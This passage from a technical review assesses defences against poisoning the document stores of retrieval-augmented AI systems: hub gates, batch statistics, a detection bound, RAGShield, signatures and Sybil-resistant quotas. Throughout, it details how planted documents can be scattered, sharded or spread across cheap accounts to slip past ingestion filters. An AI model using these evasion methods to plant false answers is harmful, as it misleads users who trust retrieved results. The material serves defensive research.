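A filter can check numbers more strictly. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) extracts amounts and percentages from government documents, links each to its subject, and records them in a registry. It compares a document's values with those from other sources when the document arrives or when the system retrieves it. Embeddings are almost useless for this. In one of Patil's tests, a $50,000 change to a tax deduction left the two texts with a similarity of 0.9998.

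Patil altered figures in text from the US tax authority to create 430 attacks, and the registry caught all of them. The attacks covered only values that appeared in at least two places, which was true of 86 of the 199 kinds of value in the registry. When a value has no match elsewhere, the software marks it "unverified" instead of suspicious. The false-positive test used 100 passages with no government figures to check, so its 0% result does not show how often the registry would flag a legitimate change in a tax threshold.

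In a separate test, Patil tried seven ways of disguising a figure, and 31% of the attempts got past the software. Writing "fifteen thousand dollars" or "$15.5K" was enough. The ferry attacker's "three days" would probably get past it too. The registry also depends on most sources being honest. If it counts ten accounts as ten sources, ten planted documents can create that majority.

An operator could require support for every new claim instead of looking for contradictions. *Bidirectional RAG* (2025) does this before a system stores its own generated answers. A separate model estimates how strongly the retrieved documents support each sentence, and the average score must reach 0.65. The system also checks the answer's citations and rejects near-copies of stored text. Requiring support makes sense for answers that should contain nothing new, but applying it to all incoming documents would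 reject most new information.

### Counting the queries a document would enter

Pathak and Sharma's hub gate ignores what a document claims and estimates how widely the system would retrieve it. It works as follows.

1. The operator chooses *M* sentinel queries. Pathak and Sharma used 5,571, made up of half their evaluation queries and the centres of 500 topic clusters.
2. For each sentinel *q<sub>j</sub>*, the gate stores *τ<sub>j</sub>*, the similarity of the *k*-th best document in the collection. A new document must beat this score to enter the sentinel's top-k.
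3. When a document *d* arrives, the gate calculates the share of sentinels whose top-k it would enter:

$$h(d)=\frac{1}{M}\,\bigl|\{\,j: d\cdot q_j>\tau_j\,\}\bigr|$$

4. If *h(d)* is below a threshold *θ*, the gate admits the document. Otherwise it holds the document for review.
5. After admitting a document, the gate updates *τ<sub>j</sub>* for every sentinel whose top-k has changed.

Pathak and Sharma set *θ* to about 0.0007 so that the gate would hold about 1% of a separate sample of 5,000 ordinary documents. With 5,571 sentinels, that threshold corresponds to about 3.9 top-k lists, so a document that would enter three lists (a score of 0.0005) passes, and one that would enter four (0.0007) goes to review. A planted text about the ferry company's refund deadline might enter only one list, and its score of 0.0002 would let it pass.

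Hubs score far higher. The attacks included hubs built to attract queries in general and hubs built for a single topic, and the gate caught every hub of both kinds at its main operating point (a recall of 1.0). These hubs were constructed vectors, and the attacker's queries did not overlap with the sentinels. The attacker could make a single-topic hub less conspicuous by penalising it for attracting queries on other subjects, but this also made the hub less useful.

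| Strength of the penalty | Topic's queries that retrieve the hub | Share of all sentinels | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 21.1% | 100% |
| 2 (main operating point) | 59% | 6.6% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 1.1% | 92.5% |
| 8 | 7% | nearly 0% | 35.5% |

When Pathak and Sharma used HotFlip to turn single-topic hubs into actual text, the gate's recall averaged 0.91 over five runs, with a low of 0.79. The text was not fluent, so a perplexity filter might catch some of the hubs that the gate missed. The choice of embedding model matters more. The gate caught all of the constructed single-topic hubs with four of the five models, but only 58% with E5-large.

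The gate produced few false positives for most documents. It held 1.2% of random documents, 1.1% of definitions and overviews, and none of 1,500 passages from Simple English Wikipedia. But it held 86% of naturally popular documents, which Pathak and Sharma defined as the 1% that the system retrieved most often. It held 94% of such documents in a second collection, drawn from general web and encyclopedia text.

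At a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, the gate would hold about 1,200 of the 100,000 documents in the main collection. Those it flagged included 862 of the 1,000 most popular documents, so roughly seven in ten false alarms would concern the documents users need most. This is partly due to the design, because the queries used to identify the popular documents probably included many of the sentinels. Still, a reviewer cannot treat a high score as strong evidence of an attack. Pathak and Sharma suggest using provenance to tell popular documents from malicious hubs, but they did not build a combined system.

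The score also depends on how well the sentinels represent real questions. The correlation between *h(d)* and a full count over all queries was 0.77 with half of the available queries as sentinels and 0.98 with all of them. In a small medical collection with 50 queries, a hub for a single topic could evade the gate and still work.

### Cisco's periodic scan

Cisco's open-source detector looks for hubs that are already in the index. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a scan that runs a large sample of queries and counts how often each document appears in the results, giving more weight to high ranks and close matches. It then measures how far each count lies above the median, in units of the typical deviation from it. The scan uses the median because a few extreme hubs barely change it, whereas they would distort an average.

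The scan combines this score with others, including whether a document's hits come from many unrelated topics and whether it keeps those hits when the scan slightly alters the queries. The operator sets an alert budget, which is the share of documents that people will review. In each of two image collections of about 5,000 items with 10 planted hubs, the scan flagged 10 items at a budget of 0.2%, and 9 of them were hubs. At twice that budget, it flagged all 10 hubs and 10 harmless items. In a collection of financial text, the scan ranked the five planted hubs first.

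Habler and colleagues also scanned a million web passages with no planted hubs. The top 0.1% all scored below 10, whereas the hubs in the earlier tests had scored between 13 and 17. This suggests false alarms would be manageable at scale, but the hubs came from much smaller collections, so the comparison does not show what they would have scored among a million passages.

A review budget can also cause a filter to miss narrower hubs. When Habler and colleagues added 15 harmless items with very broad reach, these filled the review list and kept out all 10 hubs aimed at particular topics. Scanning with queries from the relevant topic found all 10. But Pathak and Sharma gained nothing from setting a separate threshold for each topic, and suggest that topic-level checks help only where a topic is isolated from the rest of the collection. Another reason may be that their gate holds every document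 above a fixed threshold, so one suspicious document cannot displace another.

When Pathak and Sharma ran Cisco's software on their own collection, it caught every constructed hub, as their gate had. But the gate checks documents at ingestion, while the software leaves a hub able to mislead users until the next scan. Habler and colleagues list checking during indexing as future work. They also warn that the software may miss attacks that produce few retrievals, as every document in a coordinated attack on one query does.

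### Comparing documents that arrive together

Because each of those documents looks ordinary alone, Pathak and Sharma also tested statistics for a batch, meaning a set of documents that arrive in the same period. The near-duplicate-burst statistic is a document's average similarity to its *C* closest neighbours in the batch, *N<sub>C</sub>(d)*:

$$\mathrm{sim}(d)=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{d'\in N_C(d)}\cos(d,d')$$

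In the simplest version of the coordinated attack, the planted documents had a pairwise similarity of about 0.99, and this statistic caught all of them.

The co-retrieval statistic measures whether documents would appear in results for the same queries, even if their embeddings are less alike. Let *B<sub>dj</sub>* be 1 if document *d* would enter the top-k of sentinel *j*, and 0 otherwise. Let *A<sub>j</sub>* be the number of documents in the batch that would enter it. Then

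$$\mathrm{cor}(d)=\sum_j B_{dj}\,(A_j-B_{dj})$$

For each sentinel that would retrieve *d*, the formula counts the other documents in the batch that the same sentinel would retrieve. Suppose the ferry attacker's three texts arrive together and affect two sentinels.

| Document | Enters "refund deadline" | Enters "cancelled crossing" | cor(*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text A | yes | yes | 2 + 1 = 3 |
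| Planted text B | yes | yes | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Planted text C | yes | no | 2 |

Each of the three texts appears in at most two retrieval lists, so they all pass the hub gate, but the co-retrieval score shows that they are retrieved for the same questions.

Legitimate documents about one topic also cluster. If the ferry company opens a new route and uploads 40 pages about it, the pages will resemble one another and enter results for the same few sentinels. A defender who tested the statistics only against random documents would see the filter do very well, then find it blocking the company's own upload. Pathak and Sharma therefore set both thresholds on bulk uploads of real documents about the same topic, allowing 1% false positives. This comparison is harder because the statistics measure how closely documents cluster around a subject, whatever the uploader's purpose.

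The thresholds must allow such uploads, and an attacker who knows the thresholds can vary the planted documents enough that several pass both tests. Documents submitted weeks apart would never be in the same batch.

### What the hub gate stops

The gate does seriously hinder an attacker who wants to spread one message across many questions. At the main operating point, a single-topic hub would enter the results of about 370 sentinels, while a document that passes the gate can enter at most three. To reach the same sentinels, the attacker would need at least 123 admitted documents, and these would take only one place in each top-k.

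An attacker who targets one question does not need a text that is retrieved for many questions. Pathak and Sharma left single-query and multi-document attacks out of the gate's scope, so its recall figures do not apply to those attacks. The gate scores each text separately, so if an attacker submits ten texts about a refund deadline, it scores the tenth without taking account of the first nine.

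## Why geometry at ingestion cannot separate an attack from a niche upload

An operator who compares documents as they arrive has to tolerate niche uploads, which are legitimate batches of similar documents on a subject the knowledge base barely covers. Pathak and Sharma argue that an attacker can exploit that tolerance. They let an attacker adapt to their batch tests, prove a limit on every test that uses the same evidence, and train a classifier to estimate how tight the limit is. The proof is short and correct, but most of the conclusion depends on the estimate, which is more open to doubt.

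### Spreading the documents out

Pathak and Sharma anticipated part of this problem in their earlier paper on the hub gate, where they proposed a monitor to detect many documents gathering in one region, each too inconspicuous for the gate to hold. The near-duplicate-burst and co-retrieval tests do roughly the same thing. An attacker can respond by scattering the documents more widely around the target query.

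Planted documents can be less similar to each other than to the query they target. Suppose each has similarity *c* to the query, and they lie around it in random directions. In 1,024 dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so two planted documents have a similarity of about *c*² to each other. The tenth genuine result in the main tests scored about 0.68.

| Similarity to the query | Similarity between two planted documents | Lead over the tenth genuine result |
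|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

At 0.80, the planted documents are no longer near-duplicates, but each still outranks the tenth genuine result. The extra spread does lose the attacker some places to the best genuine results, which score above 0.68.

Pathak and Sharma varied the spread with a width setting. The near-duplicate test caught narrow groups, and the co-retrieval test caught most of the documents in wider ones. But at widths between about 0.5 and 0.75, some documents passed every test and still reached the top ten. An attacker who chose the best width kept 4.5 of the ten places on average over five runs, compared with all ten when only the hub gate was used.

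Stricter thresholds still left the attacker with about 4.5 places at every false-positive rate up to 10% that the researchers could set. The number fell to zero only when the co-retrieval test flagged any document that shared even one sentinel with another document in its batch, and that rule also flagged every legitimate single-topic batch.

An attacker can still change an answer with fewer than half of the places. Kumar and Sahaym note that some attacks published since *PoisonedRAG* need only one planted passage per question. But Pathak and Sharma's figure of 88% comes from runs in which the attacker held all ten places, so it does not apply to an attack that these tests have cut down to 4.5 places.

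Reducing the number of sentinels from 5,570 to 1,114 doubled the attacker's share of the top ten from 44% to 88%. Large systems often split an index into shards on different machines. If each shard tests only its own new documents, an attacker can also avoid detection by spreading the documents so that no shard receives more than one. A test across all the shards would again catch narrow groups, but not wider ones.

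### Other collections and embedding models

Pathak and Sharma repeated the test on general web text and with five embedding models. The middle column gives the share of target queries for which the hub gate admitted a single planted document.

| Setting | Single document admitted | Places kept, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and biomedicine, BGE-large (main test) | 50.6% | 4.5 |
| General web text | 89.9% | 7.8 |
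| Five-model test: MiniLM-L6 | 61% | 8.3 |
| Five-model test: BGE-base | 74% | 8.7 |
| Five-model test: BGE-large | 69% | 8.8 |
| Five-model test: GTE-large | 78% | 7.6 |
| Five-model test: E5-large | 9% | 9.3 |

The figure for BGE-large is 4.5 places in the main test and 8.8 in the five-model test. The researchers rebuilt the sentinels, thresholds and legitimate batches for each model in the five-model test, and they warn against comparing its figures with the main result. The gap between the two BGE-large figures is more than twice the gap between the best and worst of the five models, so the table can't rank the models. It also only weakly supports Pathak and Sharma's suggestion that general web text is harder to defend because it offers more outlying directions. It does support their narrower claim that the attacker kept a substantial share everywhere.

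With E5-large, the gate rejected a single planted document for 91% of targets, but the coordinated attack did better than with any other model. A low admission rate for single documents therefore does not show how well a gate will withstand a group.

### What the proposition proves

An attacker who beats two tests might still be caught by a new one, so Pathak and Sharma's proposition is meant to cover future tests too. It applies to any rule that decides whether to flag a document using only the embeddings of the sentinel queries and the documents in the same batch.

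Let *A* be the distribution of attack batches at a given width, and *B* the distribution of legitimate batches on a single topic, with the same number of documents in each batch. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of batches:

$$\mathrm{TV}(A,B)=\sup_{S}\,\lvert A(S)-B(S)\rvert$$

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. The proof takes three steps.

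1. Any test divides the possible batches into a set *F* that it flags and a remainder that it passes.
2. The test's recall is the probability that an attack batch falls in *F*, or *A(F)*. Its false-positive rate is *B(F)*.
3. *F* is one of the sets *S* in the definition, so the difference between *A(F)* and *B(F)* cannot be larger than the largest difference over all sets.

$$\text{recall}-\text{false-positive rate}\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(A,B)$$

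Adding randomness to the test does not avoid the bound. Once the random numbers are fixed, the test is deterministic and obeys the bound, so the average over all draws obeys it too. The attacker also chooses the width, so the defender faces the smallest distance that any width allows.

If the distance is 0.05, a test with a 1% false-positive rate can catch at most 6% of attack batches. That ceiling rises to 51% at a distance of 0.5 and to 96% at 0.95. The bound always holds, but it rules out a useful filter only when the distance is close to zero.

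Even the 6% may be out of reach. Suppose a test can only tell whether a batch is tight, medium or loose.

| Type of batch | Share of legitimate batches | Share of attack batches |
|---|---|---|
| Tight | 20% | 22% |
| Medium | 50% | 53% |
| Loose | 30% | 25% |

Flagging all tight and medium batches catches 75% of attacks but also flags 70% of legitimate uploads, so the distance here is 0.05. An operator who can tolerate only 1% false positives does best by flagging one tight batch in twenty, which catches 1.1% of attacks.

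The inequality is a standard result that has nothing in particular to do with retrieval. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on monitoring self-improving agents, derives it from the same definition and notes that it covers everything supplied to the monitor, including reference records. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) applies it to detecting AI-generated images and gives the matching ceiling for AUC:

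$$\mathrm{AUC}\le\tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2$$

At a distance of 0.05, no detector's AUC can exceed 0.549. Finding the distance for real uploads is the hard part, and it cannot be done by proof.

Pathak and Sharma treat the attacker's 4.5 surviving places as a sign that the distance is near zero. This is weak evidence because the figure is a count of documents, while the proposition is about batches. An operator who reviews everything that arrived with a flagged document will find the attack even if the tests flag only one of ten planted documents. An average of 4.5 could also mean that whole groups passed for some targets and failed for others. The trained classifier provides stronger evidence.

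### Why the two kinds of batch can look alike

The ferry company's 40 pages about its new route form a close group in a part of the space that few sentinels cover. An attacker who plants texts about refunds on that route produces much the same pattern.

The hub gate admits a planted document only if it would enter few sentinels' results. This pushes the attacker towards the same regions of embedding space as a legitimate niche upload. Pathak and Sharma argue that the useful difference between the two is demand, meaning whether real users ask about the subject, and that an embedding does not record it.

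They tested this by training a gradient-boosted classifier, a model that combines many small decision trees, on thousands of attack and legitimate batches. Its inputs covered how similar the documents in a batch were, how spread out they were, how many sentinels each document would reach, how much the documents' results overlapped, and how close the batch lay to the sentinels.

The outcome depended on which legitimate batches the researchers used for comparison.

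| Legitimate batches | AUC |
|---|---|
| Existing content, including tight topics and topics with few sentinels | 1.00 |
| Real topic batches moved to places where the hub gate would admit them | 0.46 |

An AUC of 0.46 is no better than guessing. When set to a 1% false-positive rate on a stream of legitimate content that included moved batches, the classifier flagged attacks and moved batches at nearly the same rate, 4.2% and 3.8%.

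In a further test, the researchers rotated a real topic batch as a rigid group until it surrounded the target query. Rotation leaves every angle within the group unchanged, so no test of the group's shape can tell the copy from the original. Only its position relative to the sentinels identified the copy as an attack. The classifier that scored 1.00 had therefore learned to recognise an unusual location, which a harmless upload on a new subject may share.

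The researchers also tried actual text made with HotFlip. It took 9.2 of the ten places, 7.0 of them with documents that passed the tests, and the classifier could not distinguish it from the moved batches either, but a perplexity filter catches HotFlip text. The fluent documents from the end-to-end test had passed the hub gate and the perplexity filter, but they shared the query's phrasing, so they may be too alike to pass a near-duplicate test. An embedding filter caught most groups of Lee and Kim's reworded passages, which suggests the same. Scattering vectors is easy, but it could be considerably harder to write ten fluent texts that make the same claim and are scattered just as widely.

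### How common are these uploads?

The comparison that produced 0.46 nearly guaranteed its result. It tested attacks whose shape could copy a real topic batch against real topic batches that the researchers had moved to the kind of place an attacker would choose. The test shows that an attacker who can place documents freely can imitate a legitimate batch, but not that legitimate uploaders produce batches in those places. The real topics with few sentinels were easy to tell from attacks.

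Pathak and Sharma reply that attacks should not be compared with existing content. They argue that a coordinated attack has to sit where the sentinels are sparse, and most existing content does not, so a filter that exploits this difference would also hold back uploads on new subjects. They have a point, because the sentinels came from queries and topic clusters that reflect what the collection already covers, which leaves a new subject with no sentinels of its own.

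The comparison with existing content therefore overstates how well the defense works, while the moved batches understate it. A fairer experiment would remove a real subject and its queries from the collection, rebuild the sentinels without it, and then upload the subject as if it were new, with no need to move any vectors.

Until someone runs such an experiment, a simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a share *p* of legitimate batches is indistinguishable from attacks, and the rest are easy to recognise. Any test that flags a share *r* of attacks must flag the same share of these lookalikes, which alone produces a false-positive rate of *pr*. Therefore

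$$\text{recall}\le\frac{\text{false-positive rate}}{p}$$

| Lookalikes among legitimate batches | Highest possible recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% |
| 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 26% | 4% |

The last row appears to describe Pathak and Sharma's experiment. Their classifier flagged 1% of the legitimate stream but 3.8% of the moved batches. If it flagged almost nothing else, as its perfect score against existing content suggests, the moved batches made up about 26% of the stream. The formula then gives a recall of 3.8%, close to the 4.2% they measured. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on how many lookalikes the researchers put into the stream.

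For such a mixture, this calculation also sets a stricter limit than the proposition. With 26% lookalikes, the total variation distance would be 0.74, and the proposition alone would permit a recall of 75% at the same false-positive rate. The AUC would be 0.87, but a detector with a good AUC can still perform poorly at the threshold an operator uses. Kumar and Sahaym found this with their own detector, which had an AUC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of planted documents at its chosen threshold.

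The seriousness of the problem therefore depends on how often an operator receives new subjects. A company wiki that seldom receives them could hold every batch that arrives in a sparsely covered region for human review. The same policy would overwhelm reviewers at a public forum or a news archive, where new subjects arrive every day.

Research on detecting AI-written text faces a similar difficulty. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) notes that the usual limits assume a single, known distribution of harmless writing, although students write in many ways. Harmless uploads vary just as much between knowledge bases, so one measured distance cannot work for all of them. This variation does not always favour the defender, who must estimate what legitimate uploads look like before some of them exist. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, offers exploratory evidence that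 a collection's make-up affects both how feasible poisoning is and how hard it is to detect. Pathak and Sharma leave other patterns of legitimate uploading to future work.

### What a failed classifier can show

There is also a logical gap between the classifier's result and the claim about every possible test. Pathak and Sharma write that their best classifier sets an upper limit on how well any ingestion-time statistic could do. It sets a lower limit. If attacks and legitimate batches are equally common, the best possible accuracy is

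$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}(A,B)$$

A classifier with 90% accuracy would prove that the distance is at least 0.8, but one that only matches chance proves only that it is at least zero, which is always true. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) explains that a classifier reveals the true distance only if its error approaches the lowest achievable. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point in a different field, noting that a classifier's rule is only one of the rules that the definition considers.

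Pathak and Sharma answer that they gave a strong learner thousands of examples and every signal a batch test could compute. The classifier's failure is real evidence, especially against the idea that combining known statistics would solve the problem. But its inputs were summaries of each batch, and a model trained on the raw embeddings might find a pattern that those summaries leave out. Real text also occupies only part of the embedding space, so a batch that researchers have moved might sit where no genuine document would. The comparison would then be weak evidence about genuine uploads.

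More data could help if the distance is small but not zero. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) answered a similar impossibility claim by showing that a small distance grows as independent samples accumulate. The number of samples needed rises roughly with the inverse square of the distance, so a distance of 0.05 would require some multiple of 400. This helps little when an attacker needs about ten documents for one question, and those documents aren't independent because they are written together. Extra data might be more useful against a campaign like Dark Sourcery, which targeted hundreds of brands, if a defender could tell that the batches were connected.

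### Evidence the proposition leaves out

Pathak and Sharma say in their abstract that a coordinated attacker defeats "every ingestion-time filter", but their proposition applies only to tests that use embeddings and sentinels. A filter at ingestion can also read the text, compare its claims with stored documents and check who sent it.

The ferry company's 40 pages would probably include timetables, fares, port directions and rules about pets, but ten texts planted to control one answer have to keep repeating the same claim. A language model could look for that repetition when the documents arrive, without knowing what users will ask. An attacker could respond by surrounding the claim with varied, accurate material, and it isn't clear whether the check would still work. The 4.2% figure doesn't show whether it would, because the classifier never received any text.

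The same inequality would hold for a text-based filter, with a new distance that takes the text into account. That distance might be much larger than the one for embeddings alone, and someone would have to measure it. Pathak and Sharma tested one filter outside their defined class, the perplexity filter, and it caught none of their fluent documents. They did not test filters that check claims, so this result doesn't show whether those would work.

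They also accept that the limit does not apply to a defender who knows where documents come from. They describe using provenance as moving beyond admission, although a system can check a document's source when it arrives. Their practical conclusion therefore covers only admission based on geometry, which is narrower than the term "ingestion-time" suggests.

Pathak and Sharma define their class as having no access to user demand because, at ingestion, nobody has yet asked the target question. That is true of a new system, but users of one that has been running for a year may have asked about refund deadlines every day, and the operator can check the query log before admitting another document on refunds. Most of the sentinels in the experiments were queries from the evaluation set, so the gate already used a sample of what people ask.

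Using more of the log would require little extra computation. Pathak and Sharma measured 0.18 milliseconds to score a document against 5,571 sentinels and less than half a millisecond against their full set of queries, though updating the thresholds takes additional computation. They reply that more sentinels reduce the attacker's share without eliminating it. The evidence for this stops at 5,570 sentinels, but a busy service may have millions of past queries, so nobody knows where the attacker's share would level off.

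A log still cannot contain questions about a ferry route that the company announced this morning. The argument is strongest for subjects like that, because the system has to decide without any record of demand for either the attacker's documents or the company's. Pathak and Sharma recommend a query-time defence, which waits for users to ask and then watches which documents they retrieve.

### Independent evidence

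Other researchers have tested parts of this argument, mostly the attack. Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, planted five documents per question in two scientific collections. When the documents contained only the question's text, BGE-small, a smaller relative of Pathak and Sharma's main model, ranked at least one of them in the top ten for each of the 623 questions. This confirms that a few well-aimed documents can get retrieved. However, the study did not include a hub gate or batch test, and it did not generate answers.

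*Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an ingestion detector that does not draw on Pathak and Sharma's work. The detector measures how much the two halves of a passage repeat each other and how far the passage lies from its ten nearest neighbours in the collection. It caught 125 of 128 planted passages written to the recipe it was tuned on, but only 4 of 64 written to another recipe. It also refused 65 of 320 clean items, or about 20%. Because these tests used single passages, they do not measure the distance in the proposition, but they do show that a detector with high recall on one attack may miss most of another.

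The limit itself has received less scrutiny. Kumar and Sahaym cite it as a reason to run their detector at query time, when it can use the user's question, but they did not retest it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect RAG systems, lists Pathak and Sharma's work among filters that act at admission.

Embedding geometry has worked well against published attacks once a question is known. In 862 of the 900 cases that *GuardRAG* examined, all the retrieved poisoned documents fell into a single cluster. A defender at query time compares only the few documents retrieved for one question and does not have to judge every new subject that arrives. The attacks in those cases followed recipes from earlier papers, so the result does not show how well clustering would work against documents scattered as widely as Pathak and Sharma's.

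## Checking who supplied a document

A filter that can identify a document's source is not subject to the geometric limit. Pathak and Sharma write that provenance moves the problem "from geometry to identity", and that open channels usually have no way to establish identity.

Checking the source also has a limit, because the same inequality holds when the filter receives each batch together with its source. Knowing the source can increase the distance between attacks and legitimate uploads but never reduce it, and by how much depends on the attacker's access.

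Suppose attacks and niche uploads have identical embeddings, but 99% of legitimate uploads and only 5% of attacks come from known accounts. A filter that rejects every upload from an unknown account then catches 95% of attacks and wrongly rejects 1% of legitimate uploads. If anyone could get a known account in a minute, the filter would catch almost no attacks.

### Signatures, custody, trust levels and quotas

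A publisher signs a document by computing its hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes) and signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder signed this exact text. If the ferry company signs its refund policy, a planted text presented as the policy will fail the check.

A signature on a PDF does not cover the chunks in the index, because software first extracts the text and splits it. In a chain of custody, each program that processes the document signs a record of the hashes of its input and output, so the operator can trace a chunk back to the original file. Attackers also target these steps. Patil cites PhantomText, an attack that hides text in a file for the loading software to extract, with a reported success rate of 74%.

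Once the operator knows the sources, it can assign them trust levels. It might admit documents from the legal department automatically and send customer uploads to a reviewer. It can also limit how many documents each source may add, or how many of the top-k results may come from one source. If k is ten and the limit is two results per source, an attacker needs five sources to fill all ten.

These measures establish who supplied a text and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is true. For example, an honest employee can sign an outdated policy.

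### RAGShield

Patil based the first version of RAGShield, published in April 2026, on an analogy with software supply chains. (The registry of figures described earlier came in a later version.) A company that installs software depends on components and build tools from many suppliers, and an attacker can tamper with any of them. In response, software producers keep signed records of how they built each program, and Google's SLSA framework grades how much assurance those records give. Patil's analogy treats documents as the components and the knowledge base as the supply chain that needs checking.

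The system has five layers:

1. When a document arrives, the system checks its hash and signature, and rejects unsigned or forged documents.
2. Retrieval gives more weight to documents from more trusted sources.
3. The system compares new documents with stored ones. It looks for contradictions, claims that no other source supports, and figures far from the usual values.
4. Answers cite the provenance of the documents behind them.
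5. An audit log connects each question to its response.

Patil tested the system on 500 passages and 200 questions from Natural Questions, against five kinds of attacker. The table gives the attack success rate for four of them, and the provenance check also stopped the fifth.

| Attacker | No defence | Provenance check only | Comparison only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with unsigned documents | 13.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
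| Forger of signatures | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider with valid credentials | 8.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Insider who also plants supporting documents | 11.0% | 11.0% | 0% | 0% |

The provenance check was no better against an insider than having no defence. Patil shows that this must hold for any defence that checks only signatures, because an insider can change a document and sign the new version with a valid key, and the system then verifies the signature and admits the document. An outsider who steals a key can do the same. Patil cites as a precedent the SolarWinds compromise of 2020, in which attackers inserted malicious code into a software company's own signed updates.

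The results are less informative about what provenance adds. Even without signatures, comparing documents stopped every attacker in the test, so the full system could not do better. The attacks were also weak, succeeding on at most 13% of questions without a defence, compared with 97% in Zou and colleagues' tests on questions from the same collection.

Every legitimate document in the test passed the provenance check, but most real government documents would fail it because, as Patil acknowledges, agencies lack the infrastructure to sign them. The US Government Publishing Office already signs Federal Register documents, and Patil proposes that agencies extend the practice in stages.

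The full system failed against one further attack, in which an insider replaced 20 stored documents with copies that differed in a single number, such as "1789" for "1788". The attack succeeded on 17.5% of questions. RAGShield detected none of the changes because its comparison layer used documents already in the collection as the baseline. Patil recommends recording every document's hash at deployment and requiring a new sign-off for each change. A second person would need to give that sign-off, since the insider could otherwise approve their own edit.

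Provenance checks added to an old collection do not verify the documents already in it. New attacks still failed when up to 2% of the stored documents had been poisoned before RAGShield started, but they succeeded 12.9% of the time when 10% had been poisoned.

### One attacker with many names

Quotas work only if the operator can tell sources apart. Pathak and Sharma's attacker can submit ten documents from ten accounts, and each account will be within its quota.

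Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) gave this problem its name. Douceur, then at Microsoft Research, studied peer-to-peer networks, which keep copies of a file on several computers in case some are hostile. A hostile computer that poses as many may end up holding every copy. Without a central authority, a network can try to tell participants apart by giving each one a task that uses up resources, such as a computational puzzle. Douceur proved that this approach has severe limits:

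- An attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as *ρ* participants. If an old phone can solve the puzzle, a data centre can solve it many times over.
- Unless the network tests everyone at once, an attacker can pass one test, free the computer, and take the next under a new name. The number of false identities then has no limit.
- If *q* accepted members can vouch for a newcomer, an attacker who controls *q* identities can admit any number of others.
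- If honest members test newcomers at different times, even a weak attacker can multiply. With 1,000 members and ten vouchers required, one computer can obtain 100 identities by satisfying ten members at a time.

Websites that set a puzzle at sign-up have the second weakness, because they never test all their users at the same moment.

Douceur's proofs concern systems without a trusted authority, but the operator of a knowledge base can act as one. Doing so is expensive. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that an authority must ensure each party receives only one identity, which in practice takes a manual or in-person check. The authority must also discover and revoke lost or stolen identities.

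An attacker would struggle to obtain some forms of identity ten times over, such as employment contracts, identity documents checked in person and cash deposits. Email addresses are easy to obtain in bulk. An account's age and posting history fall in between, because a patient attacker can open accounts early and wait. Domain names are cheap enough that the Pravda network ran more than 150 sites.

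If an attacker plants *m* documents, the quota is *c* documents per source, and each identity costs *p*, the identities cost

$$\left\lceil\frac{m}{c}\right\rceil\times p$$

If each account can upload only one document, an attacker who wants to plant ten documents needs ten accounts. These cost \$10 in total at \$1 each, or \$2,000 at \$200 each. If the quota applies separately to each subject, the attacker can reuse the same ten accounts to target the next question at no extra cost. An overall quota prevents this, but it would also block the ferry employee who uploads 40 pages about a new route, so it makes more sense to apply it only to sources that the operator has not verified.

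Counting the sources that support a claim has the same weakness as a quota. In Patil's test, the insider who planted supporting documents failed because the system gave contradictions with authoritative documents priority over any number of documents that agreed with the false claim. That protection needs an authoritative document on the subject.

### How many sources the operator must trust

The simplest policy is to reject every document from an untrusted source. Its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate documents that come from untrusted sources. In their paper on the hub gate, Pathak and Sharma calculated that this policy stays within a 1% false-positive rate only if the operator already trusts at least 99% of legitimate sources. The policy caught all of their planted hubs, but only because they assumed that no attacker had a trusted source.

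The calculation is correct if every source supplies the same number of documents. Otherwise, it should use the share of documents instead of the share of sources. Suppose ten departments write 9,900 of a company's 10,000 documents, and 100 outsiders write one each. Trusting the ten departments is enough to cover 99% of the documents, although they are only 9% of the sources. On a forum where thousands of newcomers post once, trusted sources can't cover 99% of the posts.

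Pathak and Sharma later suggested, but did not test, a narrower rule that requires a trusted source only when several documents converge on the same subject. If a share *b* of legitimate documents belongs to such groups, and the operator trusts the sources of a share *t* of the documents in those groups, the false-positive rate is *b*(1 − *t*).

| Legitimate documents in converging groups | Share of those the operator must trust for 1% false positives |
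|---|---|
| 100% (the rule covers every document) | 99% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% | 0% |

This makes provenance much more practical and applies the check where geometric methods fail. The condition may still be hard to meet, because new subjects often come from new contributors whom the operator has had no chance to vet. The rule must also compare each new document with those already stored, since an attacker can spread the group over several weeks.

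### Closed collections and the open web

A company that indexes only its employees' documents can meet even the 99% condition, because its staff already log in under their own names. Insiders and stolen accounts remain a risk. Many company systems that look closed also accept text from outsiders. If the ferry company's assistant indexes support tickets, any customer can add text, so the operator should give tickets a lower trust level than the policies.

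Nobody can vet every publisher on the open web. A search service can favour well-known sites instead, but strangers write much of what appears on them. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested how a short comment on such a site can affect deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report with citations.

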